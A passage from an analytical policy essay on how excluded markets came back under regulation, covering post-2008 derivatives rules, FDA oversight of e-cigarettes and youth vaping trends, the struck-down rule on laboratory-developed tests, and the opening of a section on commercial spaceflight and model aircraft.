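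Firms also set aside much more money now. ISDA (2026) found that the largest firms held $524.7 billion in initial margin on uncleared derivatives at the end of 2025. Clearinghouses required another $423.5 billion for interest-rate and credit default swaps. Firms would set aside some of this money without the law, since private agreements sometimes required margin before 2008.

The derivatives market as a whole is larger than it was before the new rules. The total notional amount was $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, compared with $684 trillion in mid-2008, and gross market value was slightly higher too. Credit default swaps, however, shrank from $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007 to $11 trillion. Part of that decline came from dealers canceling trades that offset each other, so it can't all be credited to the new rules. The 1998 warnings that regulation would wreck the market or send it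 overseas look badly exaggerated.

It is harder to say how much safer the system is, because no dealer as large as Lehman has failed since. The best evidence for clearing comes from Lehman's failure. LCH, a London clearinghouse, was on the other side of about $9 trillion of Lehman's interest-rate swaps, and it closed them out within weeks without using up the margin Lehman had posted.

LCH's success has also made it very hard to replace. *Q2 2026 cleared rates swaps* (2026), published by the data company Clarus, reports that LCH cleared $70.3 trillion of the $73.4 trillion in the main type of dollar interest-rate swap that quarter, or 96%. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that mandatory clearing concentrates in a few large clearinghouses the risks that many firms used to share. The objection is serious, because a clearinghouse has to survive the failure of its biggest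 members, probably during a panic, and if it couldn't, almost every large dealer would be affected at once. But the old market was also concentrated, in fewer than a dozen dealers with much less margin behind their promises. Depending on a clearinghouse that regulators can inspect seems better than depending on AIG, though governments could hardly allow that clearinghouse to fail.

Margin creates a risk of its own, because firms have to find cash quickly when prices move. In September 2022, British pension funds faced collateral calls on derivatives and similar borrowing after interest rates jumped. They sold government bonds to raise the money, which pushed bond prices down and led to more calls, until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19.3 billion of bonds. Most of the funds were solvent. Like AIG, they owed cash based on a market price, and rules that require prompt collateral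 can't remove that problem.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Sixteen years after the law, regulators are trying to simplify the system. In June 2026 the CFTC and SEC asked the public how to improve the reports that firms send them. The CFTC alone can require up to 128 pieces of data on a trade, and the *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) acknowledges that this complexity may have contributed "significantly" to inaccurate, incomplete or late data. The SEC has also promised that until November 2029 it won't penalize firms for certain departures from its reporting rules, so that they can report to both agencies in roughly the same way.

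That makes the CFTC's next step look badly timed. On July 17 it ended the separate daily reports on large positions in physical commodity swaps, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). The industry had a reasonable argument for ending them. SIFMA, ISDA and FIA's *Sunset of Large Trader Reporting (LTR) for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026) points out that the CFTC introduced the reports in 2011 as a temporary measure until full swap reporting existed. But a second set of figures is most useful when the first may be unreliable, so fixing the main reports before dropping these would have been more cautious.

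The agencies also asked whether a firm that follows one agency's rules could sometimes skip the other's. This could avoid a lot of duplicated work without much loss of oversight, if the agencies share what they learn. In July they asked whether firms could post collateral (margin) against their combined positions under both sets of rules. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarizes this request.

Newer products are testing how broad the 2010 definition is. Prediction markets sell event contracts, which pay out if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Lucy (2026), in *CFTC files two 'swap' definition change rules to White House*, reports that by October 2026 the CFTC had sent the White House proposals that would treat these contracts as swaps but exclude "casino-style" gambling products. The broad definition thus kept a largely new market from automatically falling outside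 the law, but it did not guarantee strict oversight. Dumas (2025), in *The CFTC's Role in Financial Stability from Deregulation to Reform*, written for an advocacy group that favors tougher rules, complains that exchanges can list such products by self-certifying that they comply. Dumas also notes that the CFTC has not restored the test, removed by the 2000 act, of whether a contract serves the public interest.

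### Could it have happened without the crisis?

Congress brought one part of the market back under regulation before the crash. After Enron's bankruptcy, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed closing the loophole for electronic energy trading, but the Senate blocked one attempt in 2002 and rejected another in 2003. In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth lost about $6 billion on natural gas, partly through trades on an electronic market that the loophole exempted. A Senate investigation followed, and in the spring of 2008 Congress gave the CFTC power over electronic contracts whose prices other traders relied on. The President's Working Group had said in 1999 that new rules might become necessary in roughly this situation.

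This is the best evidence that a return to regulation was possible without a general crisis. But it took six and a half years, two spectacular failures, and voter anger about energy prices. It also did not cover credit default swaps or other financial contracts, which few voters had heard of in early 2008 and which were making money for the firms that understood them best.

Congress could have used the periodic renewal of the CFTC's authorization to reconsider the exclusion. The 2000 authorization expired in 2005, and Congress didn't renew it until the same 2008 law. It had little pressure to act on time, because the CFTC keeps its powers even when its authorization has expired. The authorization expired again in September 2013, and the agency carried on as before.

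Some of what Title VII requires would probably have come anyway. The New York Fed had already persuaded dealers to clean up their paperwork, and clearing was growing without a mandate. Dealers had good reasons to want both. Compulsory margin and oversight of firms like AIG seem less likely to have come without the law. AIG's swaps were profitable largely because it did not have to set money aside, so it's hard to see why it would have volunteered for either requirement, or who would have imposed them before 2008.

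Congress already had a plan when the crisis came. Greenberger (2011), who helped write Born's 1998 release, told a Senate committee that the release was meant to open a discussion of the kind of regulation that Title VII now contains. The proposals were old, as Romano would expect of a crisis law, but they had been written for this market and for roughly the problem that occurred.

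## E-cigarettes and the spread of use while rules were delayed

E-cigarettes reached the American market in 2007, and the FDA first tried to regulate them under drug law. It considered them unapproved drug-device combinations and stopped shipments at the border. Two importers challenged this in *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2010), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act while the case was pending, which let the importers argue that e-cigarettes belonged under tobacco law because their nicotine came from tobacco.

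The importers won in January 2010 and again on appeal that December, in *Sottera v. FDA*. The appeals court's opinion, by Senior Judge Williams (2010), relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that kept ordinary tobacco products out of drug law, as Carvajal (2010) explains in *Yes, e-cigarettes are Tobacco Products (Not Drugs/Devices)*. The FDA could still use drug law against a company that sold e-cigarettes as a treatment.

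Under drug law, a maker has to prove that a product is safe and effective before selling it. The ruling therefore ended a near-ban and left e-cigarettes with almost no federal product rules until the FDA could write a rule bringing them under the 2009 law.

The FDA proposed its rule in April 2014 and finished it in May 2016. The market grew so fast during those two years that the agency had to redo its estimates. According to American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*, the FDA raised its estimate of affected businesses from 25 to 200, and of the time needed for premarket applications from 135,432 hours to more than 1.2 million, about a ninefold increase. Paperwork is only one part of the work of bringing excluded products back under oversight.

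### The postponement and the court order

The rule took effect on August 8, 2016. Any e-cigarette introduced after that date needed FDA authorization first, while products already on sale could stay on the market until their makers applied. The law exempted products that had been on the market by February 15, 2007, a date the FDA kept despite much debate, according to Convenience Store News' *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Deeming Regulation*. E-cigarettes were barely on the market by then, so nearly all of them faced full premarket review. A maker had to show that selling its product would protect public health overall, taking into account smokers who might switch and young people who might start. The law firm Venable (2016) thought the expense of review could eliminate much of the industry.

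In July 2017, the FDA's new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, moved the deadline for e-cigarette applications from November 2018 to August 8, 2022. The agency expected companies to keep selling their products during the review, according to OHS Online's *FDA to Seek Lower Nicotine Levels in Cigarettes* (2017).

Besides sparing the industry, Gottlieb wanted smokers to have another source of nicotine, because the FDA was considering cutting the nicotine in ordinary cigarettes to levels that would not addict people. The ASCO Post reported that the agency wanted time to develop standards and to encourage products that might help smokers quit. In *Embracing Harm Reduction, FDA Gives E-Cigarette Industry a Regulatory Reprieve*, the libertarian magazine Reason welcomed the change and noted that many people had expected the rules to put most e-cigarette companies out of business.

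Pediatricians and health groups sued the FDA in March 2018. In May 2019 Paul Grimm, a federal district judge in Maryland, ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* said the decision went against "a tidal wave" of refusals to order the FDA to take enforcement action. The FDA's mistake seems to have been announcing a waiver of several years for a whole industry, which looked more like rewriting the statute than choosing which violations to pursue.

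In *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Food and Drug Administration*, Grimm (2019) ordered a remedy that gave companies ten months to apply. The American Lung Association, one of the plaintiffs, quotes his finding of "a purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the premarket requirements. When the pandemic began, the FDA asked for another 120 days, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland granted in its *Order* (2020). The new deadline was September 9, 2020, almost ten years after *Sottera*. A product whose maker applied on time could stay on sale for up to another year.

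### What the youth surveys can show

The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students each year whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days. *Notes from the Field* (Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues) gives the high school figures for 2011, 2017 and 2018, and *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Arrazola, Singh and colleagues, 2015) gives the 2014 figure. *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* is the title of two reports, one with the 2019 and 2020 figures (Gentzke, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and one with the 2024 figure (Jamal, Park-Lee and Birdsey). FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* has the newest results.

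| Survey year | High school students using e-cigarettes | Regulation that year |
|---|---:|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | The FDA announces that it will write a rule |
| 2014 | 13.4% | The FDA proposes the rule in April |
| 2015 | 16.0% | The rule is still unfinished |
| 2016 | 11.3% | The rule takes effect in August |
| 2017 | 11.7% | The FDA postpones applications in July |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Health groups sue in March |
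| 2019 | 27.5% | The court sets an earlier deadline in July |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications are due in September |
| 2024 | 7.8% | The FDA authorizes its first menthol e-cigarettes in June |
| 2025 | 7.1% | The Supreme Court rules for the FDA in April |

Judge Grimm found that the FDA's delay had contributed to the surge in youth use, according to a summary of the case by Tobacco Control Laws (2019), *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration*. The dates make this plausible, since use more than doubled in the two years after the postponement, but the surveys don't show what caused the rise. Cullen and colleagues think the 2018 jump was likely due to the popularity of devices shaped like USB drives, such as Juul, which were easy to hide, high in nicotine and available in flavors that young people liked.

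Juul could have stayed on sale through both the 2018 and 2019 surveys even if the FDA had not postponed the deadline in 2017, which also weakens the postponement as an explanation. Under the previous timetable, applications were not due until November 2018, and the 2016 rule allowed about another year of sales during review. That period would have covered the 2019 survey, since schools take part in the first half of the year. The postponement may still have had an indirect effect if companies marketed their products more boldly because review was five years away.

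The FDA's slow start on the rule after *Sottera* probably mattered more. Juul went on sale in June 2015, about 14 months before the rule took effect. If the FDA had finished the rule by early 2015, Juul would have needed authorization before selling its first device.

Use also fell twice for reasons that had little to do with premarket review. The first fall, from 16.0% to 11.3%, came before the rule took effect. Jamal, Gentzke and colleagues suggest in *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students* that local restrictions and education campaigns contributed. The second fall appeared in the 2020 survey, which closed in March, six months before applications were due. Gentzke and colleagues list several likely causes, including a new federal minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco and local limits on flavors. The FDA had also announced in January that it would prioritize enforcement against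 certain flavored products.

The figures are imperfect. The wording of the question changed in 2014 and again in 2015, as Wang, Gentzke and colleagues (2018) note in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, and the survey moved from paper to computers in 2019. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) reports that school participation fell from an average of 78% between 2011 and 2019 to 36% in 2025. These problems could easily hide or exaggerate a small change, but they are unlikely to account for the rise to 27.5% or most of the fall since. The latest fall in youth use, between 2024 and 2025, was not statistically significant, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

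The lung injuries of 2019 should not count as a result of the FDA's delay. By February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recorded about 2,800 cases that led to hospitalization or death, including 68 deaths. Most of the patients had vaped products containing THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, often bought from informal sellers. *Vitamin E Acetate in Bronchoalveolar-Lavage Fluid Associated with EVALI* (Blount et al., 2020) reported finding vitamin E acetate, an oil that sellers used to dilute THC, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. Some patients reported using only nicotine, so vitamin E acetate may not explain every case. But an earlier deadline for tobacco applications would have done little about illegal cannabis cartridges.

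### The cost of strict rules to smokers

E-cigarettes expose smokers to far fewer toxic chemicals than cigarettes do, so a rule that takes e-cigarettes off the market can cause harm. The law professor Jonathan Adler argued this in Tobacco Business, a trade magazine. He predicted that the FDA's rule would shrink the market and probably do more harm than good to public health.

Trials support part of Adler's argument. In *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, Hajek and colleagues (2019) assigned 886 smokers at English stop-smoking clinics to a refillable e-cigarette or to nicotine-replacement products such as patches and gum, with counseling for both groups. After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2022) combined six such trials in *Electronic cigarettes for smoking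 cessation* and estimated that e-cigarettes helped about four more people in every hundred quit than nicotine replacement did.

The people in Hajek's trial wanted to stop smoking and had help, so the result may not apply to everyone who buys an e-cigarette in a shop. Of those who quit smoking with e-cigarettes, 80% were still using them a year later. They were still taking nicotine, although giving up cigarettes is the larger health gain.

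As vaping grew, cigarette use among high school students fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 8.1% in 2018, according to *Vital Signs* (Gentzke, Creamer and colleagues, 2019). Some students may have vaped instead of smoking, though youth smoking had already been declining for years. Use of any tobacco product, a category that includes e-cigarettes, was slightly higher in 2018 than in 2011.

This evidence is a good argument against a sudden ban but a weaker one for leaving a whole market unreviewed, because the trials tested particular devices on adult smokers and could not show which of thousands of products would attract teenagers. An early rule with an affordable application might have kept some e-cigarettes available to smokers while stopping others before they spread. The FDA's actual rule was so expensive to comply with that small companies had good reason to want it delayed.

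### Millions of applications at once

By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied to sell about 6.5 million products. The number was so large partly because each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size could count as a separate product. To finish within the court's one-year grace period, the FDA would have had to rule on about 18,000 applications a day.

The FDA coped with the applications by looking for reasons to reject them in bulk. It refused to consider about 4.5 million products from one company because the paperwork was incomplete. For flavored products, reviewers checked whether the company had a randomized trial, a study following users over time or similarly strong evidence that its flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavor did. If not, the FDA generally denied the application without a full review. By September 2021 it had acted on about 93%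 of the applications and denied more than 946,000 flavored products, but had not yet authorized any e-cigarettes.

The FDA took longer to decide on the products with the most customers. Juul applied in 2020, and the FDA denied its application in 2022, withdrew the denial in 2024 and authorized the products in July 2025. That brought the number of authorized e-cigarette products to 39, most of them from large companies that could pay for the studies.

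The FDA had the legal authority for all this. In *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food and Drug Administration*, which Tobacco Control Laws summarizes, a federal appeals court rejected an industry challenge to the review process, though the FDA later lost its case over laboratory tests. But the bulk denials led to years of further lawsuits. Companies complained that the FDA had told them they might not need long studies, then rejected their applications for not including any. They also said the agency had told them their plans for keeping products away from children were important, but then had not read those plans.

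A federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed with the companies in 2024. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, holding that the FDA's demands for evidence were consistent enough with its earlier guidance. It sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether the result would have been different if the FDA had considered the marketing plans.

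In August 2026, an appeals court overturned FDA decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavored products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court found that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban". Six years after the deadline, the FDA was still defending the shortcut it had used to get through the applications.

### The market outside the review

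Some companies avoided the process by switching to nicotine made in a laboratory. The 2009 law covered products made or derived from tobacco, so these companies argued that the FDA had no power over theirs. Congress closed this gap in March 2022, in another large spending law, and companies then applied to sell nearly a million more products.

Others sold without authorization. Geek Bar was the most popular brand among young users in 2025, and 64.1% of them had used it in the past month. Elf Bar, Lost Mary and Raz came next. Seaman Jones and colleagues trace all four brands to two companies in Shenzhen, China, and none of the brands has FDA authorization. Vuse, which belongs to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and has some authorized products, was fifth at 15.9%. Two-thirds of young users mainly used disposable devices, whereas the FDA's January 2020 enforcement policy had focused on flavored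 cartridges.

The FDA became more permissive in 2026. On May 5, FDA (2026) authorized four Glas products, including the first fruit flavors. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, in *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026), objected that the decision endangered progress against cancer. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, describes an agency memo on a three-month study in which smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes. The fruit flavors did not do significantly better than tobacco flavor, the comparison the FDA had used to deny many earlier applications.

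The FDA responded that Glas did not need to show an extra benefit because young people would probably be unable to use the products. Users have to prove their age, pair the device with a phone and pass repeated biometric checks, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* announcement. In August the agency also authorized a new Juul device with age verification, CBS News reported in *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

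If the locks work, the FDA may have found a way to let smokers have flavored products while keeping them from teenagers. But the locks do nothing about brands whose makers ignore the review, and most young users choose those brands. In May the FDA published guidelines that could let more unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto the market. Senior officials in its tobacco center had not known the decision was coming, according to the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

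## Laboratory-developed tests and a return blocked in court

A recent law let the FDA extend its authority to e-cigarettes by rule, but the agency's claim to authority over laboratory-developed tests rested only on its own reading of a 1976 law that it had rarely applied to laboratories.

If a hospital's doctors want to look for a rare mutation and no company sells a test kit for it, the hospital's laboratory can develop its own test, buy the chemicals and instruments, and run the test on patients' samples. The laboratory receives samples and sends back results, but the test is performed only there. A company that wanted to sell hospitals a kit for the same mutation would generally need the FDA's permission first.

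The FDA's power over the kit comes from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Congress treated newness as a reason for more review by placing any new kind of device in the strictest class, where it stays unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a lower-risk device already on the market.

The FDA did not apply that system to laboratories because their tests were mostly simple and familiar. According to the agency's 2024 rule, laboratories in 1976 tended to run small numbers of tests by hand for local patients, using components that were legal to sell for medical use. The tests were often for rare diseases or resembled well-understood standard ones, and doctors who knew the patient interpreted the results. The FDA's restraint "developed as a matter of practice", so there was no initial decision that could have set an end date or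 listed the changes that would justify a review.

### How the newest tests came under an old exclusion

Almost everything on that list later changed. Large laboratory companies now test huge numbers of samples from all over the country on automated equipment and interpret the results with software. Their tests assess inherited cancer risk, help doctors choose cancer drugs, and screen pregnancies for genetic disorders by examining DNA in the mother's blood. Such a test could still fall into the same category as a hospital's handmade test from 1976, as long as a single laboratory designed, made and used it.

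By 2024 the FDA could only estimate how many laboratory-developed tests there were. The economic analysis for the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* estimates that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,000 tests and would introduce or substantially change about 10,000 a year. It puts their 2023 revenue at about $20 billion.

These figures are much less precise than they look. New York was the only state the FDA knew of that required approval for such tests, and about 50 of its 500 suitable laboratories offered them. The FDA assumed that 10% of laboratories nationwide did too. Its low and high estimates for the number of tests were about 40,000 and 158,000. Kit manufacturers have to register and list their products, so the FDA could have counted the kits.

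The lack of a list also affected safety. The FDA once learned from manufacturers' problem reports that high doses of biotin, a vitamin supplement, were distorting the results of certain tests. Manufacturers redesigned several of them. The FDA could not identify laboratories' own tests with the same flaw, and in 2024 it thought that some laboratories might still be giving patients wrong results.

Some businesses seem to have sought out the exclusion. The FDA described software developers that offered programs for high-risk medical uses through partnerships with laboratories, and contract manufacturers that called themselves consultants while designing tests for laboratories to run. Kit manufacturers also had less reason to invent new tests, because a laboratory could offer a similar test without the FDA review they had to pay for. It is hard to tell how much of the growth this explains, because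 genetic sequencing became far cheaper over the same period and laboratories would have used it under almost any rules.

### The evidence of harm

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies and inspects laboratories and sets qualifications for their staff under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). But CMS does not evaluate a test's performance before a laboratory offers it to patients, and CLIA does not require laboratories to report injuries. Inspectors also do not assess clinical validity, which is how accurately a result shows whether the patient has a condition.

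A careful laboratory can therefore still mislead people. Suppose a prenatal test looks for a disorder that affects 1 pregnancy in 4,000. It catches every case and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of unaffected pregnancies. Among 100,000 women, it will correctly flag 25 and wrongly flag about 100, so four out of five positive results are wrong. A doctor who has heard only that the test is 99.9% accurate may not know to order a second test before the patient makes any decision. The FDA's labeling rules require manufacturers to disclose a test's performance and limitations, but the agency generally did not enforce those rules against laboratories.

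In November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of laboratory tests that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. Thibault (2015), in *FDA Makes Case for LDT Oversight*, lists false positives, false negatives and tests that used factors with "no clear relevance to the disease" among the problems. An FDA official called the costs "staggering", although G2 Intelligence noted that the agency had estimated them for only five of the 20 tests. The report came out just before a congressional hearing. Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, suggested that the timing may have been related to the previous hearing, where FDA officials had been questioned about their evidence of harm.

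Laboratories replied within a month. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) argued that a report supporting regulation should rest on complete and sound scientific evidence. The association also preferred the term "laboratory developed testing procedures" for the tests, which anticipated the legal argument that won ten years later.

The laboratories had a point, because 20 hand-picked cases can't show how common bad tests are. The FDA had little better data, since laboratories did not have to report injuries to it. That gap in the data is a real drawback of the exclusion, but it isn't evidence of harm. Some individual cases were still serious. In a later discussion paper, the FDA described ovarian cancer screening tests for women without symptoms. Some women had unnecessary major surgery before anyone showed that the tests did not work.

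The most famous case was Theranos, a California start-up that promised to run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It offered nearly all of them as laboratory-developed tests, without FDA review. In 2016, after newspaper investigations, Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines, and CMS moved to revoke its California laboratory's certificate under CLIA. Laboratories can therefore say that the existing system caught Theranos, but supporters of FDA review can reply that it did so only after patients had relied on the results. Theranos is also weak evidence about honest laboratories. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was later convicted of defrauding investors, and a company willing to deceive them might have tried to deceive the FDA too.

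New York told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved because of flaws in the tests' design, data or processes. In one direct comparison with an FDA-authorized test, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every genetic variant, or 8 in a later reanalysis. These figures don't measure harm to patients, but they make it hard to believe that CLIA was enough. New York's experience also suggests that a state could do much of the reviewing.

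### What review did to COVID-19 testing

The FDA's restraint had never covered tests for declared emergencies, because false results could mislead public health officials as well as harm individual patients. When the government declared the COVID-19 emergency on February 4, 2020, hospital laboratories needed FDA authorization to use their own tests for the new virus, although they could still design tests for most other viruses without it. The FDA authorized a test from the CDC the same day, but many state and local laboratories could not get it to work properly. University laboratories that had developed alternatives were still dealing with the paperwork. On February 29 the FDA changed its policy and let qualified laboratories start testing while they prepared their applications.

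The virus was spreading largely undetected during those 25 days. The CDC's faulty kits and narrow criteria for who could get a test contributed to the delay, as did review. But the FDA had authorized the faulty kits while its rules held up possible replacements, which is a serious argument against applying premarket review to laboratories in a crisis.

The FDA found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 authorization requests it received from laboratories for tests that detect the virus's genetic material. Laboratories were working in a hurry, so this may overstate how often they normally make such mistakes, but the techniques were well understood. In March 2020 the FDA also let companies sell antibody tests without authorization, and it tightened the policy in May after many of those tests turned out to be inaccurate.

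In 2022 the GAO recommended that the FDA develop a policy on unauthorized tests for future emergencies. The agency published a draft alongside its 2024 rule, and Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) reported that the FDA issued final guidance in September 2025.

### Attempts to apply the device rules

In 2006 the FDA proposed to regulate only tests that combined several measurements through an algorithm, which were then among the newest. That September the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, petitioned the agency to "cease and desist," arguing that it had no legal authority over laboratories' tests. The FDA never finished the 2006 plan. It answered the petition on July 31, 2014, the same day it told Congress about a much broader plan (FDA, 2014).

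That plan became draft guidance in October 2014. Under the draft, the FDA would have applied the device rules to most laboratory-developed tests over about nine years, starting with the riskiest. Laboratories objected to the plan itself and to the FDA's use of guidance instead of a formal rule. The agency shelved the plan in November 2016, shortly after the presidential election.

Congress then considered the VALID Act, which would have created a single system for kits and laboratories' tests, with review based on risk, and settled the question of the FDA's authority. A Senate committee added it to a bill on FDA fees in 2022, but academic medical centers and other laboratories opposed it. Congress left it out of the final fee legislation that September and the large spending law that December.

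In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced that the agency could not require review of laboratory-developed tests without first making a formal rule. The next administration withdrew that policy in November 2021.

The FDA proposed a formal rule in October 2023 and received more than 6,500 comments. Laboratories overwhelmingly opposed it. A survey of 503 laboratory respondents, *The US FDA's proposed rule on laboratory-developed tests*, found that 8% supported the proposal. Of those whose laboratories ran such tests, 61% expected to drop some of them, and only 3% thought they could afford the FDA's fees. Opponents of a rule have a reason to predict the worst, but even a much smaller loss of tests could have hurt patients with rare diseases.

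The FDA published the final rule on May 6, 2024, with five stages:

| Start of stage | What the FDA would expect of laboratories |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Report injuries, malfunctions and corrections, and keep complaint files |
| May 2026 | Register, list their tests and follow the labeling rules |
| May 2027 | Meet the remaining quality standards for design and manufacture |
| November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for premarket review |
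| May 2028 | Submit other tests that need premarket review |

This sequence would have given the FDA information about the market before it had to review applications. The agency had lacked such information when millions of e-cigarette applications arrived at once. It also exempted tests already on sale from premarket review and most quality standards unless laboratories changed them significantly. Citeline's *It's Official* called this exemption broader than expected. The exemption addressed many of the laboratories' fears but would have left most of the existing market without review. Another exemption covered tests that still resembled those of 1976, so the original exclusion would have remained where the reasons for it still applied.

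FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Proposed Rule)* (2023) put the proposal's benefits at $31.4 billion a year and its costs at $5.9 billion. Seven months later, the agency estimated the final rule's benefits at $3.5 billion and its costs at $1.3 billion. The new exemptions account for part of the change, but a benefit estimate that can fall by almost nine-tenths was never a firm basis for a decision. The FDA was also unsure what share of patients' tests were laboratory-developed, and used a range from 3.9% to 45%.

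### The Texas ruling

Two laboratory associations sued, and Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck down the whole rule on March 31, 2025, five weeks before its first stage was due to begin. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) called the result widely anticipated.

The main question was whether a laboratory's test is a "device". The legal definition lists instruments, machines, implants, "in vitro reagents" and similar articles for diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA argued that the definition does not distinguish between manufacturers, and that many laboratories use the same materials and science as companies that sell kits. The laboratories answered that they sell a professional service, not a product.

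Jordan agreed with the laboratories. He read the definition as covering physical objects, so in his view a laboratory does not make a new device by using several devices in a procedure. The FDA kept its power over the equipment and kits that laboratories buy.

He also relied on CLIA. Congress had written a separate law for laboratories in 1988 and given the main job of enforcing it to a different agency, which suggests that Congress did not think the device law already covered their tests. The FDA had a reasonable answer, since CMS itself described the two systems as complementary, with different purposes. But when Congress passed CLIA, the FDA was not applying the device law to most laboratory tests.

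The long delay hurt the FDA in another way. The 2024 rule stated that it was illegal to offer a test without meeting the device requirements, even while the agency chose not to enforce them. Opponents replied in a brief, summarized by the laboratory association AAB, that an entire industry could not plausibly have been breaking federal law openly for decades. An agency's inaction can't, in principle, change what a statute means, but a judge may reasonably wonder why nobody acted if the violation was so clear.

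### Loper Bright and powers left unused

Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, less than two months after the FDA published its rule on laboratory tests. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), Jordan cited *Loper Bright* in finding that the FDA lacked authority.

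The FDA might have lost anyway, because *Chevron* applied only to unclear laws and Jordan did not think this one left room for the FDA's reading. Still, if the agency had issued a formal rule in 2014 instead of draft guidance, it could have asked the courts to defer to its interpretation.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC, the Supreme Court held that an agency does not automatically lose a power by leaving it unused, although long disuse may be a reason to look closely at whether the power ever existed. *Loper Bright* makes that scrutiny riskier for agencies. Courts can still give weight to an agency's view of a law, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the law passed and has held it consistently since. An agency that stayed quiet for years and then changed its mind has little evidence of either.

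Congress may also legislate in the meantime as if the agency had no role. Such legislation contributed to the FDA's defeat over ordinary tobacco products in 2000, in the decision that later kept e-cigarettes out of drug law. The FDA had denied for decades that it had power over tobacco, but it had claimed power over laboratory tests since at least the 1990s. Claiming the power without regularly using it was not enough to persuade Jordan.

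Restoring oversight can therefore get gradually harder for years, then suddenly much harder when a court decides that only Congress can act. The FDA would probably have had a better case if it had required laboratories to register and report injuries from the start, even without reviewing their tests. It would have had a record of treating laboratories as manufacturers and much better evidence about injuries.

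One district court's decision does not bind other courts, and because the FDA did not appeal, no higher court has reviewed Jordan's reasoning. Agencies with clearer statutes or a longer record of enforcement may do better in court. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, nonetheless expects sweeping consequences for laboratories and the patients and doctors who depend on them.

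On September 19, 2025, the FDA removed the phrase "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory", which its 2024 rule had added to the definition of diagnostic products. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimated that the reversal would save $1.4 billion a year and forgo $3.7 billion in benefits. The agency added that the ranges around those figures overlapped, so the reversal might still be a net gain, and that it had not counted any effect on innovation.

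*FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, a notice from the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the result as a return to enforcement discretion, but only for tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Companies that merely work with a laboratory may still need the FDA's permission. Some of these companies interpreted this limit loosely before 2024. The limit still applies, and the FDA still has no general list of the tests that fall within it.

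## Human spaceflight and model aircraft, one exclusion renewed and one repealed

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 largely barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft and extended an existing ban on safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. In 2017 the FAA lost a case over model aircraft, similar to the one the FDA later lost over laboratory tests, but Congress reversed the result within seven months. The ban on model aircraft rules lasted less than seven years even though it had no end date, while the spaceflight ban, which has always had one, is now in its third decade.

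### The spaceflight learning period

In June 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first commercial craft to carry a person into space. That December the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act gave the FAA power to protect people on board, but suspended most of that power for eight years, usually called the "learning period". According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, Congress wanted to wait until there had been enough flights to learn which rules the industry needed.

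Under the exception for accidents and close calls, one company's accident would let the FAA restrict any feature or practice that contributed to it, but not set general standards for all spacecraft.

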